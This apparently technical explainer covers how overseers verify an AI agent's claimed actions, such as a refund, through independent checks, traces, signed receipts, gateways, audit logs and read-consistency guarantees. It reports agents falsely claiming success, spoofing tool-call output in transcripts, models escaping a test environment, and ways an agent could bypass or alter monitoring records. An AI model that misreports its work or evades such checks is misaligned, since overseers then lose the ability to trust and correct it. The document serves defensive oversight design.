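3. It goes through the routes by which the command could leave a lasting change. It must be able to observe or block each one, and otherwise it refuses to start.
4. It runs the command in a database transaction that it holds open, so that nothing is permanent yet. Records of the writes show both the new status and the notification, and both go into E.
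5. It compares E with A, finds the extra notification and cancels both writes. It also saves the decision, so that a later program doesn't see the database's "success" reply and carry on.

The comparison has three possible verdicts:

- **Exact:** E is complete, and E = A.
- **Diverged:** E is complete, and E ≠ A.
- **Indeterminate:** EffectMatch can't establish that E is complete.

E is complete if it includes every change this execution made within a declared boundary, with the necessary detail and the right number of repeats, and if every change in it belongs to this execution. The verdict for invoice 4711 is "diverged". If the trigger had written to a table that EffectMatch couldn't observe, E would have looked identical to A, and without the completeness condition the verdict would have been "exact". Zhang and colleagues call the whole arrangement, from the approval to the saved decision,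 the Effect Commit Contract.

EffectMatch returns "diverged" only when it has a complete view, so its "indeterminate" is stricter than the "unknown" of the refund check. In that check, an overseer who finds a $100 refund with the right reference knows the amount is wrong even without a complete view.

The most informative part of the evaluation uses 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks for which the researchers worked out A in advance from the customer's request, the initial data and the business rules. In one task, a customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled in an order with a delivered phone and an unshipped case. A requires a refund of 35 for the case and no change to the phone. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected it. In each task, they tried leaving out a write, repeating one, altering a value and changing an extra field. Of the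 48 combinations of task and fault, 39 produced a wrong result. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions (117 runs) and accepted all 36 runs without faults. A conventional safeguard, which discards the work only if a tool reports an error, accepted all 117 faulty runs.

On a wider set of 206 public tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 618 clean runs and stopped all 492 runs in which a missing or repeated write led to a wrong result. The conventional safeguard let through 276 of those 492 faulty runs and withheld 21 correct results because the tools had reported an error. For these tasks, however, A was the saved result of an earlier correct run, so the test measures how well EffectMatch enforces a correct answer that someone has already supplied.

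The perfect scores are less surprising than they look, because an exact comparison with the right answer catches every observable difference. Most of the difficulty is in writing A and observing all of E. The researchers implemented three of the 21 database tasks they considered, and the other 18 needed further support, such as additional setup or business rules. EffectMatch caught every hidden write by a trigger in the three implemented tasks. The comparison adds about a millisecond to a typical task on a local machine.

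Observing all of E is rarely possible with someone else's service. A shop can't hold a payments company's transaction open or inspect its triggers. EffectMatch instead reads the state of such services afterwards, when it can no longer prevent or undo anything. The researchers tried this on the code-hosting site GitHub by reading back five fields of an issue after each change. EffectMatch detected all 40 titles that the researchers had altered separately, but the read-back couldn't show who had altered them or whether anything outside the five fields had changed.

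A refund on order 5031 might also send the customer an email or create an accounting entry, and the payments service may not list either. The overseer can compare the refund record with every clause of the stated effect and inspect the systems the shop controls, such as its stock records and outgoing mail. It can then report only that the refund matches and that it found no unexpected change in the other systems it inspected, which is a narrower claim than "exact".

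### Who writes the condition and who reads the state

In EffectMatch, the task's owner or the application supplies A, and a trusted connection to the outside system supplies E. Zhang and colleagues warn that the check becomes "self-attestation" if the agent derives A from its own call or reports E itself. Suppose the agent misreads $120 as $210 and requests a refund of $210. If the check copies the expected amount from that request, the refund passes. If the agent also reads the record and reports a match, the overseer has no independent evidence that the refund was correct.

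An honest agent can fail in this way too. Sion and April point out that a program and its tests can agree and both be wrong if they come from the same misreading. They propose finalizing the tests before the tester sees the program, and keeping the tester away from the builder's reasoning. They tried this on three small services with 46 planted faults. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. A fresh copy of the same model caught 90.6% with tests written before it saw the program, and 95.4% once it could add more. A verifier from another company caught 85.1%, the same as the builder. Starting afresh helped even without changing models. The study tested only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that using a different model is useless.

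*StateAct* (2026) applies the same separation to agents that operate computers. When the agent reports that it is done, a separate checker receives the original task and read access to the machine, but none of the agent's messages or plans. The checker must find the real file or record that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. Under that rule, the agent's own "refund issued" note in the ticket system would not count as evidence that order 5031 was refunded.

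A shop might have a second model write the condition as well. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 19 models write programs that check other agents' work. All 19 models' programs were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. Those written by GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall in the common test setup, rejected 94.6% of wrong solutions and accepted 67.4% of right ones. In tasks that depend on the state of a system, the average model's checks accepted only 27.7% of right solutions. One check rejected all nine correct solutions because they used a harmless lookup that was missing from its list of allowed tools. The models often missed such errors when they tested their own checks, because the sample solutions were based on the same mistaken assumption.

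An overly strict check is dangerous for refunds because a false "failed" result can lead to a second payment. The instructions in *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating such checks, forbid exact matching on any field that the task doesn't fix. For example, a refund shouldn't fail the check because its "reason" field is worded differently. A person can write and approve one template per type of action, and the harness can fill in the amount and order number from the shop's own records. Before relying on the template, the shop should test it on two correct refunds with different wording and on several incorrect ones.

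### What the agent can check for itself

An agent's own checks are still useful. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work through a command line. The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases but noticed only 61% of the wrong ones. Solutions were wrong 93% of the time when the agents reported an error, but right only 52% of the time when they found none. The 52% figure partly reflects hard tasks on which many first attempts fail, and a clean check on a routine refund would be right far more often. Even so, the overseer has good reason to take an agent's report of its own mistake seriously, and much less reason to skip the independent read when the agent finds nothing wrong.

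Access to reliable evidence helps some agents more than others. Wang gave agents tool replies that misstated the outcome and let some of the agents check the actual state. Checking reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points on average, and by 51.9 points in a separate test where only part of an action had taken effect. In the main test, the reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough to avoid the false claims.

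Checking can also improve an agent's work. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) pairs an agent with an evaluator that inspects the real state and lists each requirement as satisfied, violated or unresolved. On AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, this raised the pass rate from 22.3% to 37.0% without outside feedback. Much of the gain came from choosing among several attempts, since picking the best of six with the original evaluator already reached 31.2%. A search with access to the benchmark's scores reached 42.6%.

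Having a separate critic check an agent's work seems to be a better use of effort than reminding the agent to check it. In tests on command-line tasks, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* that telling agents at the start to verify their work raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points. A critic with a fresh context raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points and cost 13% to 25% more. On order 5031, either the agent or a critic could catch a $12 refund before the agent reports to the customer, provided it reads the amount from the payments service and compares it with the customer's request.

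## Checking that a request was sent and accepted

Before comparing a refund with the stated effect, an overseer can check whether the agent requested one. The harness can record each request and reply as it happens, so there is no visibility lag and the overseer can check a second after the agent reports "refund issued".

For order 5031, an empty search fits every row of the table below. The harness's record shows which row applies.

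| What the harness recorded | What follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| No refund call | The agent did not request a refund through this harness, and its report has no basis | Whether someone else made the refund |
| A call and a refusal | This request produced no refund | Why the service refused |
| A call and no reply | The agent tried, but had no grounds for "issued" | Whether the service received the request and acted on it |
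| A call and the reply "accepted" | The service has the request | Whether it has carried out the refund, and whether a search can show it yet |
| A call and the reply "success" | The agent had grounds for its report | Whether the reply was correct |

In the first two rows, waiting for this agent's refund to appear is pointless. The first row is reliable only if the agent can't reach the payments service except through the harness. An agent with a command line and a copy of the shop's payment credentials could send a refund that the harness never records as one. It also matters who writes the record, because it must be complete and the agent must not be able to edit it.

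### The agent's own account

The agent's closing message, its ticket notes and any log file it writes may contain details that the overseer can look up, such as a refund number, but they are very weak evidence that the agent made a call.

A model can write text that looks like a tool result, and someone skimming the transcript may mistake it for a real one. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, cite a review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. The reviewers found tool-call spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An overseer should therefore take the list of calls from the harness's records, not from the transcript.

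### The harness's trace

Many harnesses record their activity as traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common definitions for them. According to its *Observability primer*, a trace records the path of a single request through several services and consists of one or more spans, each describing a piece of work. The example span in OpenTelemetry's *Traces* has a name, start and end times, a trace identifier shared by all spans in the trace, its own identifier, and a field for its parent span's identifier. That field is empty in the first span, called the root.

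The trace for order 5031 might contain three spans. The root span covers the agent's handling of the customer's message, its child covers the call to the refund tool, and that span's child covers the web request to the payments service, including the reply. If the agent never called the tool, the trace contains only the root span.

The request can also carry the trace identifier. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines HTTP headers that identify individual requests as they pass between services. The reference site http.dev gives the example `00-c8729428fcd444387165c152734897f7-ee9c3cff8b9382ae-01`. Its four parts are a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the span that sent the request, and a flag. The flag is 01 if a tracing system is collecting the trace and 00 if not.

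A payments company that supports the standard can attach spans to the shop's trace, but the shop sees them only if the company shares them. Otherwise the trace ends with the company's reply. The trace identifier may still help the company's support staff find the request in their logs. The identifier isn't proof by itself, since any sender can put any identifier in the header.

OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for naming the fields in a span, so that different tools can read them. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, and Greptime (2026) traces how quickly the wider set has changed. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools), and 1.41 required the tool's name in the name of its span. The agent and MCP conventions still had "Development"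 status in May 2026. OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*), and TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, warns developers not to assume that the names are final. A check that searches by field name could therefore miss every refund call after a software update.

The conventions do include fields for a tool call's arguments. An overseer should make sure the harness fills them in, because without them a span shows only that the agent called the refund tool, not the order or amount. TinyFish, another AI company, argues that the conventions mainly serve developers looking for bugs. The conventions identify the software that ran, but an auditor also needs to know who authorised it to act and within what limits.

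### Why traces have gaps

Storing every trace is expensive, so many companies keep only a sample. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* notes that in high-volume systems a sample of 1% or less can represent the rest very accurately. That works for measuring how fast a service is, but not for checking whether a particular refund request was sent.

In head sampling, software decides at the start whether to keep a trace, typically from the trace identifier and a fixed percentage. If a shop keeps 5% of its traces this way, a trace is equally likely to be missing after a true report and after a false one, so the overseer can learn nothing about the agent from a missing trace. In tail sampling, software decides once the trace is complete or nearly so, and it can keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. But a faulty tool that quickly returns "success" produces neither an error nor a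 delay, so these rules may discard the trace the overseer needs.

OpenTelemetry advises against sampling when a system produces only tens of small traces per second or fewer, or when regulation forbids dropping data. Most support desks issue far fewer refunds than that. A shop can sample the agent's searches if it must, but it should record every call that changes something.

If the harness records a refund only after the reply arrives, a crash between the refund and the write can also leave a real refund with no record. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a safer order for agents that run commands and edit files on a developer's computer. Before each action, a program saves the requested action and the decision to allow it, and lets the agent proceed only once both are on disk. A missing entry is then good evidence that the agent didn't act through the monitored route, but an entry without a reply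 leaves the outcome unknown. The check added about 85 milliseconds per action in Zhou's tests, which hardly matters for a refund.

Zhou also found that information can be lost before anyone signs or stores it. For one of the two coding agents in the study, the program joined a command's arguments with spaces, so different commands could produce identical records. A harness should therefore save the request exactly as sent, including the amount and the task's reference, rather than a summary.

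### Receipts signed by the harness

A trace is usually an ordinary file or database entry, and an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to edit it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the harness sign a receipt for each call. Its system, NabaOS, signs with an HMAC, a short code computed from a record and a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the code to check whether the record has changed. The model never sees the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never took place.

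The process works as follows:

1. The model requests a tool call and the harness carries it out.
2. The harness creates a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The receipt also lists the number of results and key facts, such as names or prices.
3. The harness signs the receipt and gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier.
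4. The model writes its answer and labels each factual claim as, for example, a direct result, an inference or a report that nothing was found. It also names the receipt that supports the claim.
5. Separate code looks up the receipts, verifies their signatures and compares them with the claims.

If the agent claims that it refunded order 5031 and cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the code catches this at the last step. It can also catch a wrong amount if the harness extracted the amount as one of its facts. An answer without labels counts as unsupported. About 8% of Claude's answers and 15% of those from open-weight models lacked labels. The code can still check these answers for mismatched counts and false reports of empty results.

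Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated agent answers in four languages, with an error inserted in 1,200 of the answers. NabaOS detected 94.2% of references to calls that never took place, 91.3% of false claims that a search found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. Its lowest detection rate was 78.4%, for citations of web pages the agent had never opened. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and took about 12 milliseconds per answer. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing its answers caught 45% of the errors and took three to five seconds.

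These figures are best treated as approximate. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error average 87%, even though each kind had the same number of cases. The system also missed 5.8% of the invented calls, which is odd because a receipt identifier either exists or doesn't. Basu acknowledges that deliberately inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than those agents make in practice.

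The printed signature formula covers the identifier, the tool's name, the hashes and the time. It omits the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone who could edit a stored receipt could therefore change the count unnoticed, unless the checking code recalculated it from the original output.

Anyone who can check an HMAC receipt can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. That is acceptable if the shop only wants protection against its agent's mistakes, but it is a problem in a dispute with a customer, because the shop could have written the receipt itself. Figuera (2026) similarly objects in *Notarized Agents* that receipts signed by the harness can't protect the agent's owner if whoever operates the harness is compromised.

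### A gateway's log

A gateway is a separate program through which all of an agent's calls pass on their way to outside services. Its log shows what left the harness and what came back, so it can expose a harness that reports a call it never sent. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, describes a gateway for MCP tools that runs outside the agent's process, keeps the signing key there and signs a receipt for each call. It distinguishes four outcomes:

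- **Completed:** the tool ran and returned a normal result.
- **Failed:** the tool ran and reported an error.
- **Rejected:** the tool's server refused the request before running it, for instance because an argument was invalid.
- **Crashed:** the server stopped before it replied.

Maxwell triggered each outcome ten times, and the gateway classified all 40 calls correctly. The gateway marks a crashed call as "executed" but not successful. The server may have stopped before or after sending the refund, so an overseer can conclude from the receipt only that the gateway passed on the request. The gateway also marks calls with unfamiliar error codes as "executed", so some of those calls may have been refused.

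A second program compares the agent's final reply with the receipts. In 60 test conversations that passed through the gateway, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 acceptable replies. Seven of those 13 honestly reported a failed attempt. Without the receipts, the program flagged 24 of the 34 acceptable replies. It suits a harness that asks the agent to revise its wording, but would be a poor trigger for sending another refund.

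The log misses any call that goes around the gateway, so the agent must have no other way to reach the payments service. Maxwell's version handles only tools that run as local programs, and remote tools need an additional connector. The shop usually runs the gateway itself, so a dishonest administrator could delete entries or sign false ones. The log also can't show what happened inside the payments company after the request arrived.

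### The service's audit log

Many services keep their own log of the requests they receive. This log is stronger evidence that a request arrived, because neither the agent nor the shop writes it. It can also reveal a call that bypassed the harness. But customers often see the log only after a delay, so a missing entry, like an empty search, doesn't prove that the request never arrived.

AWS's *How CloudTrail works* states that CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud service AWS, typically delivers logs within an average of about five minutes of a call, but that this is not guaranteed. Tracebit, a security company, measured the delay and found the statement accurate. The delay is occasionally much longer. In August 2022, customers in one region received events up to four hours late, according to an AWS notice preserved in IsDown's *CloudTrail event delivery delays* (2022). If a customer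 has misconfigured the storage for the logs, AWS keeps trying to deliver them for 30 days. An overseer who finds no entry after six minutes therefore has little evidence that the call was not made.

The log may also never include the call. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* explains that CloudTrail delivers only events that match the customer's settings. A customer might, for example, choose to record changes to an account's configuration but not operations on the data stored in it. AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail* (2025) notes that changes to the settings take time to reach all of AWS's systems, so it is unwise to switch logging on just before it is needed. According to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, the entries aren't in chronological order, so an overseer who wants to know whether a setting changed before or after another event must compare the recorded times rather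 than positions in the file.

A customer's administrator can usually change what the log records, and so could an agent with the same access rights. On AWS, a company with several accounts can guard against this by setting up a log for all of them that the individual accounts can't modify or delete, and running the agent in one of those accounts. AWS also provides a check that shows whether anyone has altered a log file since delivery. A payments company may offer much less, so a shop should find out what its provider records before relying on the log.

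### Receipts signed by the service

Figuera's objection to traces is that the software that misbehaves may also be the software that writes the record. In the proposed alternative, called Sello, the service that receives the request signs the receipt. Applied to order 5031, it would work like this:

1. The shop gives its agent an authorisation token that contains the shop's public encryption key. The token carries its issuer's signature, so the agent can't substitute another key.
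2. The agent sends the token with the refund request. The payments service verifies the token and then performs or refuses the refund.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, hashes of the request and reply, and the result, which is "success", "error" or "denied".
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the shop can read it, signs it with the service's own private key, and submits it to a public transparency log.
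5. The shop searches the log for a hash of the token, verifies the entry and the service's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

A transparency log is a public list that only accepts additions. Software combines all the entries into a single fingerprint, and independent witnesses sign it. If the log's operator later changes or removes an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches the one the witnesses signed.

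The receipt contains a hash of the request, not the amount. To confirm that the agent asked for $120, the overseer hashes the request saved by the harness and compares the result with the hash in the receipt. A match shows that the service received exactly that request. If the harness kept only a summary, the overseer can't make this comparison.

The log also records when it received each receipt. Someone who steals the service's signing key can put a false date in a receipt but can't change the date in the log. So the shop can keep trusting receipts that reached the log before the service cancelled the key, except any that the thief added before then.

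Receipts require little time or storage. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28, excluding the time to send it to a public log. A complete receipt is under half a kilobyte.

Missing receipts are harder to interpret. An agent that contacts no participating service generates no receipts, so an owner who sees an empty log can't tell whether the agent was idle or acting elsewhere. Figuera calls this the suppression attack. A missing receipt is more useful when the agent has made a specific claim. If the payments service always publishes receipts and the log returns all of them, the absence of a receipt for order 5031 is strong evidence against the agent's claim of "refund issued".

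Neither condition is certain. The log's operator could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. The search index may be incomplete, or the shop may search the wrong log. Figuera also suggests that services publish receipts in the background to avoid slowing their replies, so a receipt can appear later than the refund. A shop can reduce the risk of omissions by downloading the whole log or by having services publish to several logs.

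A service could also collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt. Figuera's partial answer is that a real action often involves several services, so a false receipt would have no matching receipts from the others. This helps less with refunds, where the payments company may be the only service the shop can check with.

The main obstacle for now is that no service issues Sello receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and sees no regulatory, commercial or customer pressure that would change this soon. A legal requirement might create an incentive, as might a payment system that settles only transactions with receipts. Figuera compares Sello with seven similar systems and concludes that none has the receiving service sign, although the paper also says that one of them, Signet, lets a tool's server sign its responses with its own key. Until such receipts are common, most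 overseers will have to combine the harness's or gateway's record with the service's ordinary reply and audit log.

### What a valid signature proves

Kainan and Hershman note that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete or that its claims are true. If a faulty refund tool returns "success", an honest harness or gateway will sign a receipt for that reply, and the signature will be valid even though the customer hasn't received the refund.

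In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested receipts that link an agent's claims to passages in source documents. They tampered with valid receipts in nine ways, such as changing a quotation or the order of events, and their software rejected all 144 altered versions. But it accepted all 16 misleading claims they tried whose wording resembled the source. This was by design, because the basic test of support only looked for shared words. Judging whether a source supports a claim requires a separate check from detecting tampering.

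A signed record can contradict the evidence it refers to. Zhou used a valid key to sign receipts with deliberate inconsistencies, such as a decision that differed from the one in the log entry the receipt named. The original verifier accepted five of them because it didn't compare the relevant fields, and rejected all five once Zhou added the comparisons. Besides checking the signature, an overseer's software should compare the order, amount and reference in a receipt with the stated postcondition.

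An agent could also cite a genuine receipt for the wrong action, such as another customer's refund, to support its claim about order 5031. Hu and colleagues tested a similar substitution by attaching claims to evidence from elsewhere. Checking the citation and the execution log separately caught 18% of these cases, and adding a shared run number raised this to 23%. Using a single hash to cover the claim, its evidence and the steps that led to it caught 99%. For this refund, the signed data should include the reference "refund-5031-a7", so that nobody can present the receipt as evidence for another order.

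Signing also doesn't prevent deletion. In a common design, each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. Zhou tested this with 600 entries and a separately stored fingerprint of the first 400. The fingerprint exposed the deletion when the log was cut to 350 entries, but not when it was cut to 550. A shop should therefore copy each entry promptly to a system that the agent can't reach, particularly because the disputed entry is often among the newest.

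### Why "accepted" is not "done"

A record can be complete and accurate without showing whether the action achieved anything. Suppose the agent emails the customer to explain the refund. The harness passes the message to a mail server, which replies with code 250, meaning it has accepted the message and taken responsibility for delivering or relaying it. The harness's trace and the gateway's log both show the acceptance, and a receipt signed by the mail service would confirm it.

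The server then tries to pass the message to the customer's email provider. Delivery can still fail after the server has accepted the message, for example if the address contains a typo, the mailbox is full, or the provider refuses the message as spam. The server normally sends a failure notice to the sender's address, sometimes days later, but no one will see it if the shop sends from an address that nobody reads. Some providers also discard suspected spam without telling the sender.

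A later delivery notice would be better evidence that the customer received the message, but it usually shows only that the customer's provider accepted the message, which may still have gone to spam.

Refunds have the same gap, as Adyen's reply "received" shows. For each tool, the shop should use the service's documentation to determine which replies mean that the service has accepted, completed or refused a request. The harness should record that meaning alongside the original reply. It should also save any identifier in the reply, since the overseer may need it to ask the service for the request's status. If the record for order 5031 shows only an acceptance, the overseer knows that the payments service has the request but still has to find out whether the refund exists.

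## Choosing a read that can see the change

To find out whether the refund took place, the overseer needs a read that can show it. If any of the service's copies contains "refund-5031-a7", the refund took place, although a lagging copy may not yet show that someone has since canceled it. An empty result is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the read's consistency guarantee, which is the provider's promise about which earlier writes the read will include.

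### What an empty result proves

Suppose the payments service completes the refund at noon, and two reads follow, at five and ten seconds past.

Under linearizability, the strongest of the usual guarantees, both reads show the refund, whoever makes them and whichever server answers. Each operation must appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. A read that overlaps with the write may return either the old state or the new one, but once any read has returned the refund, every later read must return it too. An empty result proves that the refund was absent at some instant during the read, but a request still in flight could take effect afterward.

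Providers more often use the term "strong consistency", which All Things Distributed defines as meaning that any access after an update completes will return the updated value. This is just as good for a refund that the service has already completed, because the definition leaves unspecified only what a read may return while the write is still running.

Bounded staleness limits how far reads can lag. If the limit is seven seconds, the read at five seconds may be empty, but the read at ten must show the refund. An empty result at ten seconds past noon would prove that no refund existed at three seconds past. According to Microsoft's *Understand consistency models*, customers of the company's Cosmos DB database can set the limit as a length of time or a number of changes. A limit of 100 changes doesn't give an overseer a deadline, because on a quiet night the next 100 changes could take hours.

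*Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data* (Terry, Demers and colleagues, 1994) defines read-your-writes, a guarantee that applies only within a session, meaning the series of reads and writes that an application makes during one run. If a read follows a write in the same session, the copy of the data on the server that handles the read must already include that write. So if an agent looks for a refund in the same session that was meant to make it, an empty result proves that the session completed no such refund or that someone has since removed it. An overseer who looks from a different session, even a few seconds after the agent, may find nothing although the refund was made and still stands, so the overseer can't tell from an empty result whether the agent made the refund.

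Their other guarantee, monotonic reads, requires each read in a session to use a copy that includes every write that affected the session's earlier results. If the read at five seconds shows the refund, an empty read at ten seconds in the same session proves that someone has removed it. If the earlier read is empty, the later one can also be empty even if the refund was made. Without this guarantee, a refund can appear and then vanish because the two reads reached different copies, so an overseer who has seen it once shouldn't take a later empty result as a reversal.

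Terry and colleagues also require the system to notify the application when it can't meet one of these guarantees. An overseer who gets such an error should record "unknown", not "no refund".

Under plain eventual consistency, both reads may be empty, or the read at five seconds may show the refund and the read at ten may not. An empty result alone therefore doesn't prove that the refund wasn't made. All Things Distributed notes that, as long as nothing fails, the maximum lag depends on communication delays, load and the number of copies. A payments company's customers rarely know any of these.

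### Why a separate checker may see less than the agent

A checker that is separate from the agent runs in a different session, so the agent's read-your-writes guarantee doesn't cover the checker's reads. In a hypothetical case from AWS's *Consistency is the new latency*, one agent sets a product's stock to 500 units in a US database. Another agent reads a copy in Mumbai that is two seconds behind, finds zero units and stops the sale.

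Microsoft Entra, which companies use to manage accounts and permissions, offers a guarantee of this kind with two restrictions. Microsoft explains that secondary copies handle all directory reads. When a program connects through Microsoft Graph, the company's programming interface, the service ties the session to one of these copies and immediately sends the session's writes there. If the program's requests reach different datacenters, they form separate sessions with independent guarantees. The guarantee also covers only programs that act for a signed-in user. Background programs often sign in as themselves, and those that do get no session consistency, so an agent that runs unattended may be unable to find an account it just created.

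Microsoft (2026) advises developers to trust a successful reply to a write and to avoid immediate reads that serve only as confirmation. That is sensible for a program that only needs to continue to its next step. An overseer still needs a read to check that the reply was correct and that the agent wrote the right values, but they shouldn't count an early "Not Found" against the agent. Readers complained below the article that scripts that had worked for years were now returning errors, so overseers may need to recheck the documentation even for a check that was reliable last year.

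The name of a setting can also mislead an overseer. Amazon's Aurora database has a SESSION consistency level, which makes a reader wait until its own earlier writes have reached the copy it is reading. An overseer has written nothing, so this level doesn't make it wait for the agent's writes. It needs the GLOBAL level, which makes a read wait until the copy has caught up to the moment the read began.

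### Passing a token to the checker

A checker can get the same protection as the agent if it knows how recent its data must be. A consistency token is a piece of data that carries this information. Terry and colleagues build theirs from version vectors, which are lists of servers with the number of the latest write received from each. For order 5031, a simple version would work like this:

1. Server A accepts the refund as its 812th write and returns the pair (A, 812) with its reply.
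2. The harness saves the pair and gives it to the overseer.
3. The overseer includes the pair in the lookup. Server B has received A's writes only up to 809, so it can't be used.
4. Server C has received them up to 815, so it answers.

If C finds no refund, visibility lag can't be the reason. Either A's 812th write was something else, or someone has removed the refund since.

Terry and colleagues leave open whether several programs can share a session, but a patent on the technique, *Method for providing session consistency guarantees*, describes how clients can clone a session. Current products such as Cosmos DB do something similar with session tokens. Microsoft's *Manage consistency levels in Azure Cosmos DB* describes how developers can manage these tokens manually, which would allow a harness to pass one to a separate checker.

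*Zanzibar* describes the permissions system behind Google Drive, YouTube and other services. ByteByteGo's *How Google Manages Trillions of Authorizations with Zanzibar* explains that when an application saves new content, it receives a token, called a zookie, with the current timestamp and stores it with the content. When someone later tries to open the content, the application sends the zookie back, and Zanzibar checks permissions using data at least as recent as the timestamp. This is close to the overseer's situation, because the person who opens a file is often not the person who changed it.

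AuthZed, whose permissions database follows Zanzibar's design, offers the same choice under the name "at_least_as_fresh". Most of its read operations default to "minimize_latency", which favours data likely to be in a cache, so an overseer who forgets to request "at_least_as_fresh" on those operations will get a weaker read.

When an agent changes an existing record, a version number can be enough to identify reads that are too old to show the change. All Things Distributed describes clients that discard any result older than the latest version they have seen. If the agent's edit produced version 8 of a customer's address, the overseer can ignore every copy that still shows version 7. This doesn't work for a new refund, because a copy that lacks the refund has no version to compare.

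A token sets only a minimum, so the overseer has to trust whoever supplies it. If the agent supplies (A, 700) instead of (A, 812), a server that has received only A's first 700 writes can answer, and its answer will omit the refund, making a true report look false. An old token can also support a misleading report. If the agent issued the refund and then canceled it, the token would allow an answer from a server that hasn't received the cancellation and still shows the refund. But no token can make a server show a refund that never existed, and one that is too high only makes the read wait or fail.

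The harness should therefore copy the token directly from the service's reply, so the agent never handles it. Even a genuine token covers only changes up to the write it came from. An overseer who needs to know whether the refund still exists should use a strongly consistent read if the service has one.

A timeout is a more serious problem, because the token normally comes in the reply, which never arrived. The procedure that Terry and colleagues describe for read-your-writes has the same problem, because the session learns a write's identifier from the server that accepted it. So neither method helps when the overseer doesn't know whether the service received the request.

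*Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* explains that a system can't guarantee read-your-writes and also answer every request during a network split. If a client loses contact with the server that took its write, the servers it can still reach may not have that write. A read with this guarantee must then wait or return an error.

### Quorum reads

Some databases get a recent answer by querying several copies of the data at once. Let N be the number of copies, W the number that must confirm a write before the database reports success, and R the number that each read queries. If R + W > N, every read queries at least one copy that confirmed the latest completed write.

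A common configuration is N = 3, W = 2 and R = 2. Suppose copies A and B confirm the refund and copy C lags behind. Any two copies include A or B, so a read will find the refund, and the reader can use version numbers to tell which answer is newer. With R = 1, R + W is only 3, and a read from C will miss the refund.

AWS's article on agents gives a current example, Amazon Keyspaces, which keeps copies of data in three separate locations within a region. Every write waits for a quorum. Reads with the LOCAL_QUORUM setting return the latest data, but reads with LOCAL_ONE may not.

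But *Quorums and Replication*, an online handbook chapter, also points out that the inequality doesn't guarantee linearizability. Suppose a write is still in progress and has reached only copy A. One read consults A and B and returns the refund. A later read consults B and C and finds nothing. Both reads consulted two copies, but linearizability doesn't allow the refund to disappear between them. A database can prevent this by copying the newest value to a second server before it answers the first read, which slows the reply.

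Writes that fail to reach their quorum are harder for an overseer to check. Riak's *Eventual Consistency* describes a client that requires all three main copies to confirm a write while one of them is down. The database returns an error, but the other two copies keep the new value, and the client can't tell what happened without another read. An agent that reported "refund failed" after such an error would be wrong. If only one copy had saved the refund, two quorum reads could return different results.

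The inequality also assumes that reads and writes use the same N copies. All Things Distributed describes systems that let both sides of a network split accept writes on newly assigned servers and merge the results afterwards. Amazon's shopping cart worked this way, so customers could keep adding items during a failure. Until the merge, a read on one side can miss a write that the other side confirmed, even if R + W is greater than N. The article also notes that choosing the latest version is easy for a single value but harder for a set. The harder case applies to an overseer who needs all the refunds on an order.

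A shop can apply these settings to databases it runs itself. It usually can't see or choose the settings a payments company uses, so it has to rely on the company's documentation.

### Strong and lagging reads in the same product

An overseer can't tell from a product's name whether a read is guaranteed to reflect a change, because one product often has several kinds of read. Five widely used services differ in which reads have this guarantee, according to their documentation.

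| Service | Reads that include a completed change | Reads that may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 (files) | Fetching or listing files | Listing buckets, the containers for files, and reading their settings |
| Amazon DynamoDB (database) | Reads with `ConsistentRead` set to true, in most setups | Default reads, global secondary indexes and caches |
| Amazon EC2 (virtual servers) | None, because the whole interface is eventually consistent | Any lookup soon after a change |
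| AWS IAM (permissions) | None, for the same reason | Any lookup until the change has spread and old cached data has expired |
| Microsoft Entra (accounts) | Reads in the session that made the change, if it acts for a signed-in user | Reads by other sessions or by programs that sign in as themselves |

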